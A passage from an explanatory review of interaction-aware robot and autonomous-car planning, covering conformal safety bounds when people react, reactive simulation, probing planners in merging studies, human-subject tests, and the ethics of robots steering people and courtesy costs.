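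*Conformal prediction* puts a safety margin around a forecast without requiring engineers to know why the forecast goes wrong. They run the prediction model on recorded walks that they did not use for training and sort the errors by size. With 99 walks and a target of 90 percent, they take the 90th smallest error as the bound. If the next walk comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the bound. This guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the order in which the walks occurred carries no information.

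In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) add these bounds to the distance an MPC planner keeps from people. Their guarantee explicitly assumes that the robot's actions don't change how people move. They consider this approximately true for a self-driving car that drives conservatively enough not to alter pedestrians' behaviour. This is the same assumption that a human-in-isolation model makes, even if the planner's prediction model is more sophisticated.

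When people do react to the robot, using a newly calculated bound can make it invalid. The new bound changes how much room the robot leaves, which changes how people walk and therefore the errors. The next walk then no longer comes from the same distribution as the recordings.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly an error bound can fail when it is calibrated on pedestrians who aren't reacting to the car. In the paper's simulation, the pedestrian moves away from the car, but the researchers deliberately left that reaction out of the prediction model. The target was for 90 percent of pedestrians to stay within the bound throughout the encounter, but almost none did. The pedestrians varied little from one another, so a bound that was slightly too small could exclude nearly all of them. A pedestrian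 who leaves the predicted region also doesn't necessarily collide with the car, especially when moving away from it.

Their remedy is to change the plan gradually and allow in advance for the reaction to each change:

$$r_{\text{new}} = q + \kappa\,\lvert r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}} \rvert$$

Here $r$ is the planner's safety radius, $q$ is the bound calculated from encounters under the old plan, and κ limits how much the errors could grow for each metre of change in the radius. In a test with simulated quadcopters, the first radius was 8 metres, $q$ was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. Solving the equation gives a new radius of 3.82 metres, which is the measured 1.31 plus an allowance of 2.51 for the change in plan. By the fifth update the radius had fallen to about 1 metre. In the pedestrian simulation, this method met the 90 percent coverage target in every round. Recalibrating each time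 without the allowance brought coverage close to zero in the early rounds, and coverage recovered only once the radius had stabilised.

The guarantee holds only if the designers know a safe radius to start with and collect a batch of encounters under each plan (1,000 in the pedestrian simulation). They also need a limit on how strongly people react, which is part of the interactive uncertainty they are trying to manage. A smooth limit may not exist for someone deciding whether to pass on the left or the right, because a small movement by the robot could make them switch sides.

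Other versions recover different guarantees:

- Binny and Dixit recalibrate repeatedly, and their guarantee applies to the behaviour on which the process settles. In simulation, their method improved success rates by up to 9.6 percent over other conformal planners.
- *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) adjusts the bound during operation, which controls the average error rate over a long period. A robot could meet a 90 percent target while failing in every narrow doorway, if doorways made up less than a tenth of its forecasts.
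- *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) reweights old data to match a new policy. In the merging example, each merge in front of a driver who wasn't slowing would count nine times as much as one in front of a driver who was. This gives the correct 50 percent, but only if the data show who was slowing, and half the answer then depends on five encounters.
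- *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits how much more often a new policy may choose an action than the old one did, so the old data stay relevant but the robot's driving can change only gradually.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the guarantee after each update to teams of different robots. It uses the robots' dynamics and algorithms to derive limits on how much the whole team responds to a change. Engineers can find such a limit for a robot by inspecting its control program, but they have to estimate it for a pedestrian.

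### Replayed and reactive people

Simulation lets engineers try new plans without endangering anyone. The simplest kind replays recordings, so each person follows the same path whatever the robot does. Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter test worked this way. Replay is effectively a human-in-isolation model, and it is accurate when people don't react to the robot. In the merging example, where merging doesn't affect whether drivers yield, a robot that merged in all 100 replayed encounters would correctly record about 50 drivers yielding.

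If people do react, replay can make a planner look worse or better than it is. If the robot slows gently in front of a replayed car, the car may hit it from behind because the recorded driver can't brake in response. The robot may also cut in front of a replayed pedestrian and get through easily, although a real pedestrian might have stopped or jumped aside.

Reactive simulators replace the recordings with a rule or a learned model. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses *optimal reciprocal collision avoidance* (ORCA), in which every simulated person heads for a goal and chooses velocities that avoid collisions with everyone else. The robot simulates how people would respond to its current plan, calculates error bounds from those responses, and plans again. With ten simulated people, 93 percent of the forecasts stayed within the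 bounds, compared with 85 percent when the bounds came from simulated crowds without a robot. Both figures were above the method's 75 percent target, which is guaranteed only if the plan and the simulated responses stop changing.

The people in the test also followed ORCA, so the robot calibrated its bounds with nearly the same rule that controlled the people around it. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why one round of recalibration was enough, and they expect real people to require more. ORCA also assumes that everyone notices the robot and tries to avoid it, so it doesn't account for someone who is distracted by a phone.

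A simulator trained on recordings can reproduce more varied behaviour, but it can also reproduce the confounding in the recordings. If engineers built one from the 100 merges without including the other driver's speed, 82 percent of its simulated drivers would yield to a forced merge. A planner trained on the same data would then appear to work well, because the simulator would have the same error. Testing the planner in a simulator built from different data would make a shared error less likely. To check the simulator itself, engineers could have a robot choose at random between safe manoeuvres near real people and compare their responses with the simulated ones.

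## Whether modelling reactions and probing repay their cost

Predicting how a driver will react takes more computing time than assuming they won't, and planning actions to learn about the driver can take several times longer still. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) compares five planners in the same simulated merge to measure the benefit of each addition. A robot car on a ramp has to join a single lane, either ahead of or behind another driver who reaches the merging point at about the same time.

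The simulated driver keeps to a preferred speed until the cars are within a set distance of each other. From then on, the driver's average acceleration is

$$\mu_\theta = K\,(v_R + \theta\,\Delta v - v_H)$$

where $v_R$ and $v_H$ are the speeds of the robot's car and the driver's, and $K$ and $\Delta v$ are constants. A cautious driver has θ = −1 and aims for a speed below the robot's, which opens a gap. An aggressive driver has θ = +1 and aims for a speed above it, which closes the gap. Each planner made 600 merges, half with cautious drivers and half with aggressive ones, from the same set of starting conditions.

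- The robust planner prepares for the worst acceleration the other driver could choose.
- Non-reactive branching plans over a scenario tree in which the driver roughly keeps their current acceleration.
- Reactive branching uses a tree in which the driver follows the rule above, as either type.
- The explicit dual planner adds an information bonus to reactive branching.
- The implicit dual planner has no bonus, but updates its belief about the driver along each branch.

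| Planner | Merged ahead | Trajectory cost | Time to complete | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 1.0% | 578.8 | 5.85 s | 0.047 s |
| Non-reactive branching | 4.6% | 314.8 | 5.22 s | 0.324 s |
| Reactive branching | 24.6% | 109.7 | 4.93 s | 0.431 s |
| Explicit dual | 47.3% | 80.6 | 4.62 s | 0.434 s |
| Implicit dual | 43.0% | 68.9 | 4.65 s | 1.148 s |

The trajectory cost adds up penalties for departing from the desired motion and for accelerating or braking, so lower is better. A planner that merged ahead of all cautious drivers and no aggressive drivers would have a merging-ahead rate of 50 percent.

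### Separating the two gains

The two branching planners differ only in how they forecast the driver, so comparing them measures the gain from modelling reactions. The reaction model raised the merging-ahead rate by 20 percentage points and cut the trajectory cost by 65 percent, but took a third more computing time. Much of the cost reduction came from smoother driving, with control effort, the sum of the squared accelerations, falling from 54.1 to 16.2. This is probably because a robot that expects no reaction has to speed up or slow down to avoid conflicts that the driver would have resolved.

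The implicit dual planner raised the merging-ahead rate by another 18 percentage points and cut the cost by a further 37 percent, but took 2.7 times as long to compute. The reaction model accounts for about five sixths of the total reduction in cost from non-reactive branching to implicit dual planning. Adding the reaction model and then switching to implicit dual planning raised the merging-ahead rate by almost equal amounts and saved almost equal amounts of time, 0.29 and 0.28 seconds.

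Not all of the second gain comes from probing. The implicit planner also learns from what it has already observed, whereas reactive branching gives the two driver types equal weight in every plan, even after the driver has started to yield. Separating the two effects would require a planner that updates its belief after every step but doesn't plan to learn. Wang and colleagues' study of clarity also lacked such a planner.

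The explicit planner merged ahead most often, yet its trajectory cost was 17 percent higher than the implicit planner's. Its bonus helps explain both results. The planner adds the following term to the cost of each predicted situation:

$$C\; b(\text{cautious})\; b(\text{aggressive})\,\big(d^2 - d_{\text{int}}^2\big)$$

Here $C$ is a weight, $d$ is the distance between the cars, and $d_{\text{int}}$ is the distance at which the driver starts to react. The product of the two beliefs is 0.25 when the types are equally likely and 0.09 when one has a probability of 90 percent. While the robot is unsure, it can lower its cost by moving closer, whether or not the driver's response would change its plan. This took a higher peak acceleration, averaging 1.52 metres per second squared compared with 0.93 for the implicit planner, and nearly twice the control effort. A car that hurries towards the merging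 point probably also gets there first more often. The trajectory cost penalises the hurry but gives no direct reward for merging ahead.

The difference in merging rates, 26 runs out of 600, could be due to chance, but the difference in cost is much too large for that. The explicit planner that Hu and Fisac tested saved no computing time, but Qi and colleagues' version avoids updating the belief along the branches. Compared with reactive branching, it took less than 1 percent more computing time and achieved 71 percent of the implicit planner's reduction in cost. A car with limited computing power might reasonably accept some unnecessary probes in exchange for faster planning.

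### Switching between planners

The slowest planner is unnecessary at most moments in traffic, so Qi and colleagues trained a neural network to choose among the robust, reactive branching and implicit dual planners at every step, based on the state of both cars and the robot's belief. They ran the planners in more than 10,000 simulated situations and labelled each situation with the simplest planner whose result came close to the best. During training, they penalised the network more for choosing a planner that was too simple than one that was too elaborate.

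The network selected the implicit dual planner in 1.4 percent of steps, reactive branching in 42.3 percent and the robust planner in 56.3 percent. The switching controller merged ahead in 44.8 percent of runs at a trajectory cost of 72.3, both close to the implicit planner's results. Its computing time averaged 0.313 seconds. At a simulated intersection without traffic lights, it crossed first in 46.2 percent of runs, compared with 48.5 percent for the implicit planner and 23.9 percent for reactive branching, and it needed 79 percent less computing time than the implicit planner.

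In one merge, the network used the implicit planner for 8.6 percent of the encounter. The car accelerated briefly, and the other driver yielded. Once the belief had settled on a cautious driver, the network switched to reactive branching, and then to the robust planner as the cars neared the merging point. An average merge lasts about 93 steps, so 1.4 percent of it is just over one step. If other probes lasted about as long as this one, roughly one merge in six included a probe.

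In this example, the robust planner took over only after the other two had settled who would go first, and when it controlled the whole merge, it almost never went ahead. Its large share therefore doesn't mean that the robot could have ignored its own influence on the driver in half the merges. The results support the first view only for the parts of an encounter where nothing is left to negotiate. They support reaction modelling more broadly, because it brought a large saving for a modest increase in computing time. Probing was worthwhile at a few moments, while the robot was still unsure about the driver and could still change its plan.

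The shares also depend on choices Qi and colleagues made. They included a reward for merging ahead in their labels, which favours the implicit planner, and concentrated the tests on situations where the cars were likely to interact. In ordinary traffic, the implicit planner's share would probably be smaller.

Switching reduces the average computing time but not the time a probe takes. The simulation moves in steps of 0.05 seconds, and each plan covers 0.75 seconds. An implicit plan takes 1.148 seconds to compute, so in a real car with the same computer, the period it covers would end before the plan was ready.

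### Testing a planner on its own model of people

The study shows which of the five planners drive more efficiently, but it can't rank them on collisions because all five had a safety rate of 100 percent. Even with no collisions in 600 runs, a planner's true collision rate could be as high as about 0.5 percent.

A bigger weakness is that the simulated driver follows the same equation that the reactive and dual planners use to predict the driver. These planners are programmed with the only two types of driver in the test and how each responds. The dual planners also start with a 50 percent belief in each type, which matches the test population. The robust and non-reactive planners don't have this information. The comparison therefore measures how much reaction modelling and probing help a robot whose model of people is right. It doesn't cover drivers who match neither type, such as a distracted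 driver who keeps their speed.

A wrong model can easily cancel the benefit of a probe. In the earlier merging example, the nudge was worth 2 because the robot was right that aggressive drivers brake only 20 percent of the time. If they actually brake with probability $q$, the nudge is worth

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 0.5 \times q \times 20 = 4 - 10q$$

This falls to zero at $q = 0.4$. If aggressive drivers brake more often than that, the robot would do better to wait without probing.

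*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extends implicit dual planning to several drivers and lanes. A neural network predicts decisions such as whether to change lanes, and the planner keeps the high-confidence predictions fixed while it solves for the rest. This made planning 2.5 times as fast on average, but most plans still took between 0.3 and 0.65 seconds, longer than the simulation's 0.2-second step. The simulated drivers again follow the planner's own model, and the tests include no planner without probing, so they don't show how much probing improves the driving.

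### When the assumed driver is wrong

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, deliberately gave a robot car the wrong model of a simulated driver. Two trucks block the robot's lane and the lane to its right, and the driver is behind the robot, in either the left or the middle lane. The robot does best by merging left ahead of the driver, who then has to slow down. One version of the robot, following Sadigh and colleagues, assumed that the driver maximises a reward and responds to the robot's plan, and it learned the weights of that reward. Another version used a neural network to learn the driver's responses.

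When the reward-based model was right, the robot using it merged ahead before it had any data on how the driver reacted to the robot. Both models had been trained on a person driving alone, but the reward included a term for avoiding other cars, so the reward-based model predicted that the driver would make room. The network's forecasts hardly changed with the robot's plan, so the robot using the network let the driver pass. It collected more data from letting drivers pass and never learned that they would make room.

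Bar-Shalom and Tse's certainty-equivalent controller was stuck in the same way. The network matched the reward-based model only after training on data from a robot that could already merge, and it needed about ten times as much data. Exploration can therefore help during training as well as within an encounter.

The researchers then changed the driver in eight ways. Some drivers had blind spots, planned only one step ahead or panicked when another car came close, and one wanted to stay ahead of the robot. The reward-based model did better than the network at first. With more data, the network matched it in most cases but didn't surpass it.

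This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the wrong forecasts partly made up for the planner looking only five steps ahead. Suppose a merge loses 3 points immediately and then gains 1 per second. A planner that looks two seconds ahead calculates a net loss of 1 and waits, even though the merge would gain 3 over six seconds. If its model wrongly predicts that the driver will slow down, and so puts the immediate loss at 1, the planner calculates a net gain and merges. The same mistake would lead to a net loss over six seconds if the immediate loss were really 8. Swamy and colleagues found that the two errors offset each other in this way with the driver who wanted to stay ahead. Several of the other changes made the driver slower, which made merging easier.

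They had also tried a task in which the robot came up behind a driver to get them to move over. Most wrong forecasts still led to the right plan in that task, so they replaced it with one where influence mattered more. How much a wrong model harms performance depends on the task and the planner as well as the size of the model's errors. Qi and colleagues' planners plan only 0.75 seconds ahead, so a longer horizon could change their results too.

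#### Newer tests with mismatched drivers

Mustafa and colleagues tested planners whose forecasts came from SMART, a model trained on recorded traffic. The simulated drivers followed a separate set of rules and ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. In 20 merges from a ramp, the planner that probed had no collisions, and the planner that ignored its influence on other drivers had two. Three planners that used reaction forecasts without probing had three to five each, because they overestimated how likely the approaching driver was to yield.

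A reaction model may therefore be worse than none if the planner doesn't allow for the model's mistakes, although the difference between two collisions and three to five could easily be chance. The most informative comparison is between the probing planner and one that forecast reactions to every candidate plan but kept the probabilities of the possible responses fixed. In 40 ramp merges and left turns across traffic, the fixed-probability planner had five collisions and the probing planner had none. The probing planner also completed 75 percent of its merges into an adjacent lane, compared with 56 percent for the other planner. Those percentages fit 16 runs rather than the 20 that the paper states, which would make the difference three merges.

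*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger test of reaction modelling without probing. Its planner, BIBeR, re-ranks candidate paths from an existing planner, SPDM, which assumes that other cars keep a constant velocity. BIBeR does this by repeatedly adjusting the robot's choice and the other drivers' likely choices to each other. The paper tests both planners in nuPlan, a simulator that scores driving from 0 to 100, with SMART controlling the other cars.

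| Type of traffic | SPDM | BIBeR |
|---|---|---|
| Broad set of scenarios | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| Random scenarios | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| Difficult scenarios | 75.0 | 75.7 |
| Lane changes | 63.4 | 70.0 |

The reaction model helped in lane changes but slightly reduced the score in routine traffic, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a car needs it only part of the time. There were only 30 lane-change scenarios, and BIBeR also had a learned predictor of other cars' paths, so modelling reactions may not account for the whole gain. To limit the harm from wrong forecasts, BIBeR compares them with what each driver does and relies more on the forecasts without reactions when those fit better. This check improved the margin before a possible collision, especially in lane changes.

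#### The choice of simulated driver

In the same study, changing the simulated drivers reversed the ranking of two planners in lane changes. DTPP, which predicts reactions to its own plan, scored 67.9 when the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard set of rules for following the car ahead. PDM-Closed, which has no reaction model and assumes constant velocities, scored 61.6. When SMART controlled the other cars, DTPP fell to 45.9 and PDM-Closed to 54.1.

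Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, explain that IDM drivers ignore cars in adjacent lanes, including a robot that is trying to merge. When the researchers replaced these drivers with SMART, nearly all the scores of 14 planners fell. *nuPlan-R* (2025) used a different learned model and also found that the ranking changed. On difficult scenarios, PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while PlanTF, which learned by imitating human drivers, rose from 60.3 to 73.4.

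The scoring may explain part of such shifts. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) points out that some nuPlan rules penalise a planner for departing from the recorded human's path, even if it drives well. Learned drivers may also not match real ones. In *AETHER* (2026), replacing the simulator's own reactive traffic with a few IDM cars changed the outcome of about half the episodes and raised the scores, but nobody had compared the simulator's own traffic with real driving.

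A driver model that looks realistic may also be a poor choice for training a robot. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, trained robot cars by reinforcement learning with eight kinds of simulated driver, then tested each car with all eight. Common measures of realism didn't consistently predict which drivers produced the best robot. One neural-network driver matched the speeds, accelerations and following distances of recorded drivers most closely, yet had a crash rate of 63 percent. Even when the researchers knew which kind of driver the robot would face in the test, training it with a different kind sometimes gave better results.

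The same crossed design would suit Qi and colleagues' five planners. Researchers could test each one with drivers who behave as the other planners assume, including some who keep the same acceleration whatever the robot does. These unresponsive drivers would be a hard test for reactive branching, which assumes that everyone responds, and would show whether the dual planners can detect a driver who fits neither of their two types.

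## Whether real people react as modelled, and when a robot may steer them

A simulated driver reacts as programmed, so only tests with people can show whether the planners' assumptions hold. The early tests used driving simulators. Sadigh and colleagues tested their best-response planner with ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals to control a car on a screen. In the control condition, the robot car's reward covered little more than speed and avoiding collisions. In the other conditions, it also included a bonus for a particular effect on the driver, such as getting them to slow down, change lanes or go first at an intersection.

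The drivers reacted in the intended direction in every task. When the robot merged in front of them, they drove more slowly than in the control condition. When it blocked two lanes, they moved towards the third. When it backed up slightly at the intersection, more of them went first. But their movements did not match those of a simulated driver who followed the planner's model exactly, so the study supports the predicted direction of the reactions more than their size. It also doesn't show that drivers maximise a reward. A simple rule that people brake when a car cuts in would have predicted the same slowing, and no planner in the study used such a rule.

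The second study, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), tested probing. Eight drivers aged 21 to 26 drove attentively in some trials and played a game on a phone in others, and the robot had to infer whether the driver was attentive or distracted. A passive version of the robot updated its belief from what it happened to observe. An active version was also rewarded for gaining information, which led it to nudge towards the driver's lane, brake in front of them or inch into an intersection.

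The active robot identified both kinds of driver more accurately. Averaged over the two robots, the probability they assigned to "attentive" was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These figures are modest compared with what the earlier nudging example required. There, going ahead gained 10 if the driver was cautious and lost 20 if they were aggressive, so the robot should go ahead only if the probability that the driver was cautious was above about 0.67. At 0.66, it would still wait. But the averages include the passive robot, so they understate what probing achieved.

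The active robot also acted on what it learned. When the driver was distracted, it moved back into its own lane, and at the intersection it stopped or even reversed to make room. But the participants had been told to be either distracted or attentive, and the robot had a model of exactly those two types, whereas a real driver might be tired, angry or unsure of the way. The large test statistics also come from many measurements of only eight people, so they are weak evidence of how much drivers in general vary. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues combined the two lines of work in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018) and reported that probing improved efficiency as well as the robot's estimates.

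### Probing a group

*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended probing from one driver to a group of people on foot. The robot estimates three personality traits for each person (psychoticism, extraversion and neuroticism) from how they walk. A neural network predicts how someone with given traits would move around others, and the robot chooses movements that should make people with different traits react differently.

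In simulations with up to tens of people, probing reduced the error in the estimated traits by 29.2 percent compared with passive observation, and reduced the robot's uncertainty by 79.9 percent. The two figures should have been closer if the uncertainty had matched the actual error in both cases, so it was either too high with passive observation or too low with probing. Even if the 79.9 percent refers to variance, the standard deviation fell by about 55 percent, nearly twice as much as the error.

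In two studies, the robot's movements also drew informative behaviour from real adults. In a further test using a computer game, the estimated traits differed between autistic and other participants. But the method assumes that personality is the only hidden influence on how people walk, so someone hurrying to catch a train could look like someone with a different personality.

### When a probe gets no answer

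The way people decide when to react may also differ from what the planners assume. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, cite evidence from economic games and traffic that people don't consistently maximise a reward. In their model, a driver has a plan, a belief about where the other car will be over the next four seconds, and a limit on how much risk they will accept. The driver keeps to the plan until the perceived risk exceeds the limit. They then look for a new plan close to the old one, such as braking harder if they are already slowing, and change strategy only if that fails.

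The driver in this model doesn't know the other car's plan. At first they expect it to keep its speed, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 metres after one second and 6.7 metres after four. They refine this estimate by watching how the car moves. The best-response planner assumes that the driver knows the robot's plan from the start.

The two models make different predictions in the corridor. Under the best-response model, the person moves 7.5 centimetres more for every 10 centimetres less that the robot moves. A person with a risk limit might not move at all until the expected gap fell below, say, half a metre. An attentive person might then not respond to a gentle nudge, and the robot could wrongly conclude that they were distracted. A stronger nudge would avoid this mistake but be more dangerous.

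Siebinga and colleagues tested the model only in simulation, where it produced plausible cautious and aggressive merges. They left a detailed comparison with human drivers to later work. Researchers could easily test its predictions with people by varying the size of a nudge and checking whether the response grows smoothly or starts suddenly.

A person who recognises a probe may also respond to it on purpose. Dragan notes that people behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them. Someone who only wants a reward goes to the nearest one, whereas someone teaching a robot may visit two equally good ones to show that both count. Similarly, a driver who understands why a car is inching forward might brake harder than necessary to make their answer clear. This would give the robot a clearer signal, but it could overestimate how strongly that driver normally reacts.

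### Reactions change with experience

Even an accurate reaction model can go out of date as people get to know the robot. Sagheb and colleagues studied this with a best-response planner whose only aims were to slow the person down and avoid collisions. Ten people drove in a simulator, and another 45 watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to yield or try to pass. Everyone met the robot car 36 times, split equally between a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. The simulator drivers first practised without the robot until they consistently reached expert scores, so that later changes were less likely to just reflect better driving.

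By their last encounters, the online participants were passing the robot significantly more often than at the start, and the simulator drivers were getting significantly further along the road. The online group's behaviour did not change significantly at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. People had an unusually good reason to resist this robot, since it slowed them down without benefiting them. A car that cut in only when it needed to might continue to influence people for longer.

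As a made-up example of such a change, suppose drivers make room for 95 percent of merges at their first meeting with the robot, and the share falls by 2 percentage points at each later meeting. With the payoffs from the best-response planning example (4 if the driver makes room, −20 if they don't, and 0 for waiting), merging stops being worthwhile at the seventh meeting. A model trained equally on the first ten meetings would forecast that 86 percent of drivers make room, for an average gain of 0.6 per merge. By the tenth meeting the true figure is 77 percent, and the robot loses an average of 1.5 per merge. Giving recent meetings more weight would reduce the error but base each forecast on less data.

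Sagheb and colleagues model this drift with two hidden quantities:

$$z_{t+1} = g_s(s_t, a_R, a_H, z_t, \rho_t), \qquad \rho_{t+1} = g_l(s_t, a_R, a_H, \rho_t)$$

Here $z$ is the person's current strategy, such as yielding or keeping to the left lane, and $\rho$ is the rule by which they change strategy. The physical state is $s$, and $a_R$ and $a_H$ are the robot's and the person's actions. An earlier method by Xie and colleagues (2021) learns how $z$ changes from one meeting to the next but treats $\rho$ as fixed. It can learn that a driver always moves into the lane where the robot last passed, but if the driver starts avoiding that lane, the method has to learn again from the beginning. Sagheb and colleagues' planner keeps a belief about both $z$ and $\rho$ and considers how its actions will change them. In three simulated tasks, it influenced people more often than a planner that tracked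 only $z$.

#### Keeping people guessing

They also tried a simplified version on a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while the drone repeatedly crossed their path. Each person met each of two versions of the drone 25 times. The best-response version always backed up when the person came within a fixed distance. The new version switched at random between a larger and a smaller distance, and spent significantly less time backing up. The best-response drone backed up for longer in its last eight meetings than in its first eight, but the difference was not significant, so this test is only weak evidence that people adapted.

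The new drone behaved this way because of an entropy bonus. Unlike the bonus for probing, this one rewarded the drone for making the person less certain of the drone's goal.

In the last study, 20 people each drove alongside a robot car in 180 encounters, split equally among three planners. The first used best-response planning, the second added random noise to it, and the third tracked both $z$ and $\rho$. At first, all three could slow people down or get them to yield, but only the third kept this effect over 30 encounters on the highway and 30 at an intersection. It also had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection. Participants found the third planner less predictable and said they changed their own driving more with it.

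### From simulators to public roads

Participants in these driving tests only lost points if they collided. People have much more to lose on a real road, so they may give way more readily, but they may do so less readily if they expect a driverless car to stop for them. Sagheb and colleagues cite a study of drivers' views and press reports from 2018 to 2021 to support the claim that people hold autonomous cars more responsible for avoiding incidents, and have new expectations about how closely they can follow. Such expectations don't show how often people yield. Customers in Trautman's cafeteria trial could react as they liked, but an operator stayed close to the robot.

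If all the cars in a driverless fleet run the same software, a city driver can learn how the whole fleet behaves from meeting any of its cars, even though the driver may rarely meet the same car twice. People could therefore adapt to driverless cars much faster than to individual human drivers. This is an inference from the simulator results, and an operator could test it by recording whether drivers in areas with many of its cars yield less over a period of months.

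If an operator makes its cars more assertive and more people then yield, it will also be hard to tell why. The new setting may have changed how people react, or it may have changed when the cars merge and in front of whom. Choosing at random between two safe settings for each trip would avoid the confounding that affects recorded traffic. The trial would also have to run long enough to detect adaptation, since all three planners in the last study worked well at first.

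### The dispute over steering

The main argument for planning a robot's influence is that the robot will influence people anyway. Sagheb and colleagues point out that a car that always yields may teach drivers to be aggressive around it, and a car that cuts in may make them defensive. A planner that ignores these effects still causes them, but nobody has considered whether they are acceptable. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* adds that cars that only try to stay out of the way end up being defensive and opaque.

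This argument shows that a robot moving among people can't avoid influencing them, but not that it may choose its movements in order to change what they do. Sagheb and colleagues use "influence" only for changes in behaviour that also increase the robot's reward, whether or not the person benefits. One of their examples is a car that keeps a speeding driver to a safe speed. In the experiments, though, the robot's reward rose whenever the person drove more slowly, even if they were already driving safely. The robot also lost only 10 for a collision, while the participants lost 100 points. The side that loses less from a collision has the advantage in a stand-off, so the planner could rely on people to back down.

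A further objection to probing is that it puts risk or inconvenience on motorway drivers who, unlike the volunteers in the simulator, haven't agreed to it. The risk also falls mostly on distracted drivers, who are least able to deal with it. A probe for attention works because attentive drivers make room and distracted ones keep going, so the distracted drivers end up closer to the robot. The 2016 study found this pattern when the robot nudged or braked in front of people. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether people would accept being probed, and that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response.

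Human drivers probe each other too, for example by inching forward at a four-way stop. But a human driver who does this shares the risk of being hurt in a crash, while an empty driverless car has nobody on board. Inching forward also signals that the driver intends to go. If robots often do it only to gather information, people may learn to ignore it, and it will stop working as a probe.

Some probes help the person being probed. In one simulation by Sadigh's group, a robot car had to find out whether the driver beside it wanted to change lanes, so it slowed down and shifted aside to make room. Drivers who wanted the space showed the robot their intention by starting to move over, and they completed the lane change sooner than with a passive robot. The robot had no reward for helping. A driver who didn't want to change lanes would have lost nothing, though someone behind the robot might have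 had to slow down.

What a probe reveals can also be sensitive. Ji and colleagues, for example, hope their approach will eventually help diagnose autism. They made their robot less aggressive to keep people comfortable, but that doesn't address the sensitivity of what it learns. Participants in a study can agree to have a robot assess their personality, but a passer-by in a station normally gets no chance to agree or refuse.

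Influence is easier to defend when it works by making the robot's intentions clear. Dragan describes robots that choose a plan whose first few steps make the rest easy to predict:

$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} P_H\big(\mathbf{u}_R^{t+1:T} \mid x_0, \mathbf{u}_R^{0:t}\big)$$

$P_H$ is the probability that someone who has watched the first part of the plan would assign to the rest. The robot may take a longer route to make its intentions clearer, and online and in-person studies suggested that people find such robots easier to coordinate with. By contrast, Sagheb and colleagues' drone kept its right of way by being hard to predict, but people who can't predict a drone are less able to stay clear of it. A predictable robot will probably wait more often, since people can learn exactly when it will give way, and a designer has to decide whether to accept that delay.

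### Putting a price on inconvenience

Designers can also limit steering by adding a *courtesy cost*, which penalises the robot for making someone else worse off. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* defines it as

$$C_{\text{court}} = \max\big\{0,\; C_H(\mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H) - C_H^{\text{alt}}\big\}$$

where $C_H$ is the person's cost under the robot's plan and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is their cost in some alternative situation. The planner multiplies the difference by a weight $\lambda_c$ and adds it to the robot's own cost. The subtraction matters because a robot that simply added the person's whole cost to its own would pay for delays it had nothing to do with, and could become too cautious. The robot gets no bonus for leaving the person better off than in the alternative. The paper bases this on the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

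The paper considers three alternatives: the robot is absent, it does whatever is best for the person, or it keeps doing what it was already doing. In the earlier corridor example, the robot and the person both wanted a metre between them, and a robot that counted on the person's response moved only 16 centimetres. The person's cost is zero if the robot is absent or moves a full metre for them. If the robot keeps going straight, the person's cost is as high as under the worst plan the robot is considering, so no plan makes them worse off.

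| Alternative for comparison | Courtesy weight | Robot moves | Person moves | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot absent, or fully helpful | 1 | 48 cm | 39 cm | 87 cm |
| Robot absent, or fully helpful | 3 | 71 cm | 22 cm | 93 cm |
| Robot keeps going straight | Any | 16 cm | 63 cm | 79 cm |

With the last alternative, the courtesy cost has no effect here, however large its weight. The choice of alternative also mattered in one of the paper's simulations, in which a driver wanted to turn right into the path of a robot car. When the alternative was that the robot kept its speed, the robot went first, because the driver would have had to slow down anyway. With the other two alternatives, the robot braked and let the driver go.

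In a simulated merge, increasing the weight on the courtesy cost made the robot leave a larger gap, until the driver no longer had to brake. When the driver started out slightly faster, the courteous robot merged behind them instead. Adding the courtesy cost to a model of human drivers brought its predictions significantly closer to recorded traffic, which suggests that people give some thought to the inconvenience they cause.

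Two later papers measure courtesy differently. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) rewards the robot for changing the other driver's behaviour as little as possible:

$$R_{\text{court}} = e^{-D_{KL}\left[P(\mathbf{u}_O \mid x_O)\,\|\,P(\mathbf{u}_O \mid x, \mathbf{u}_E)\right]}$$

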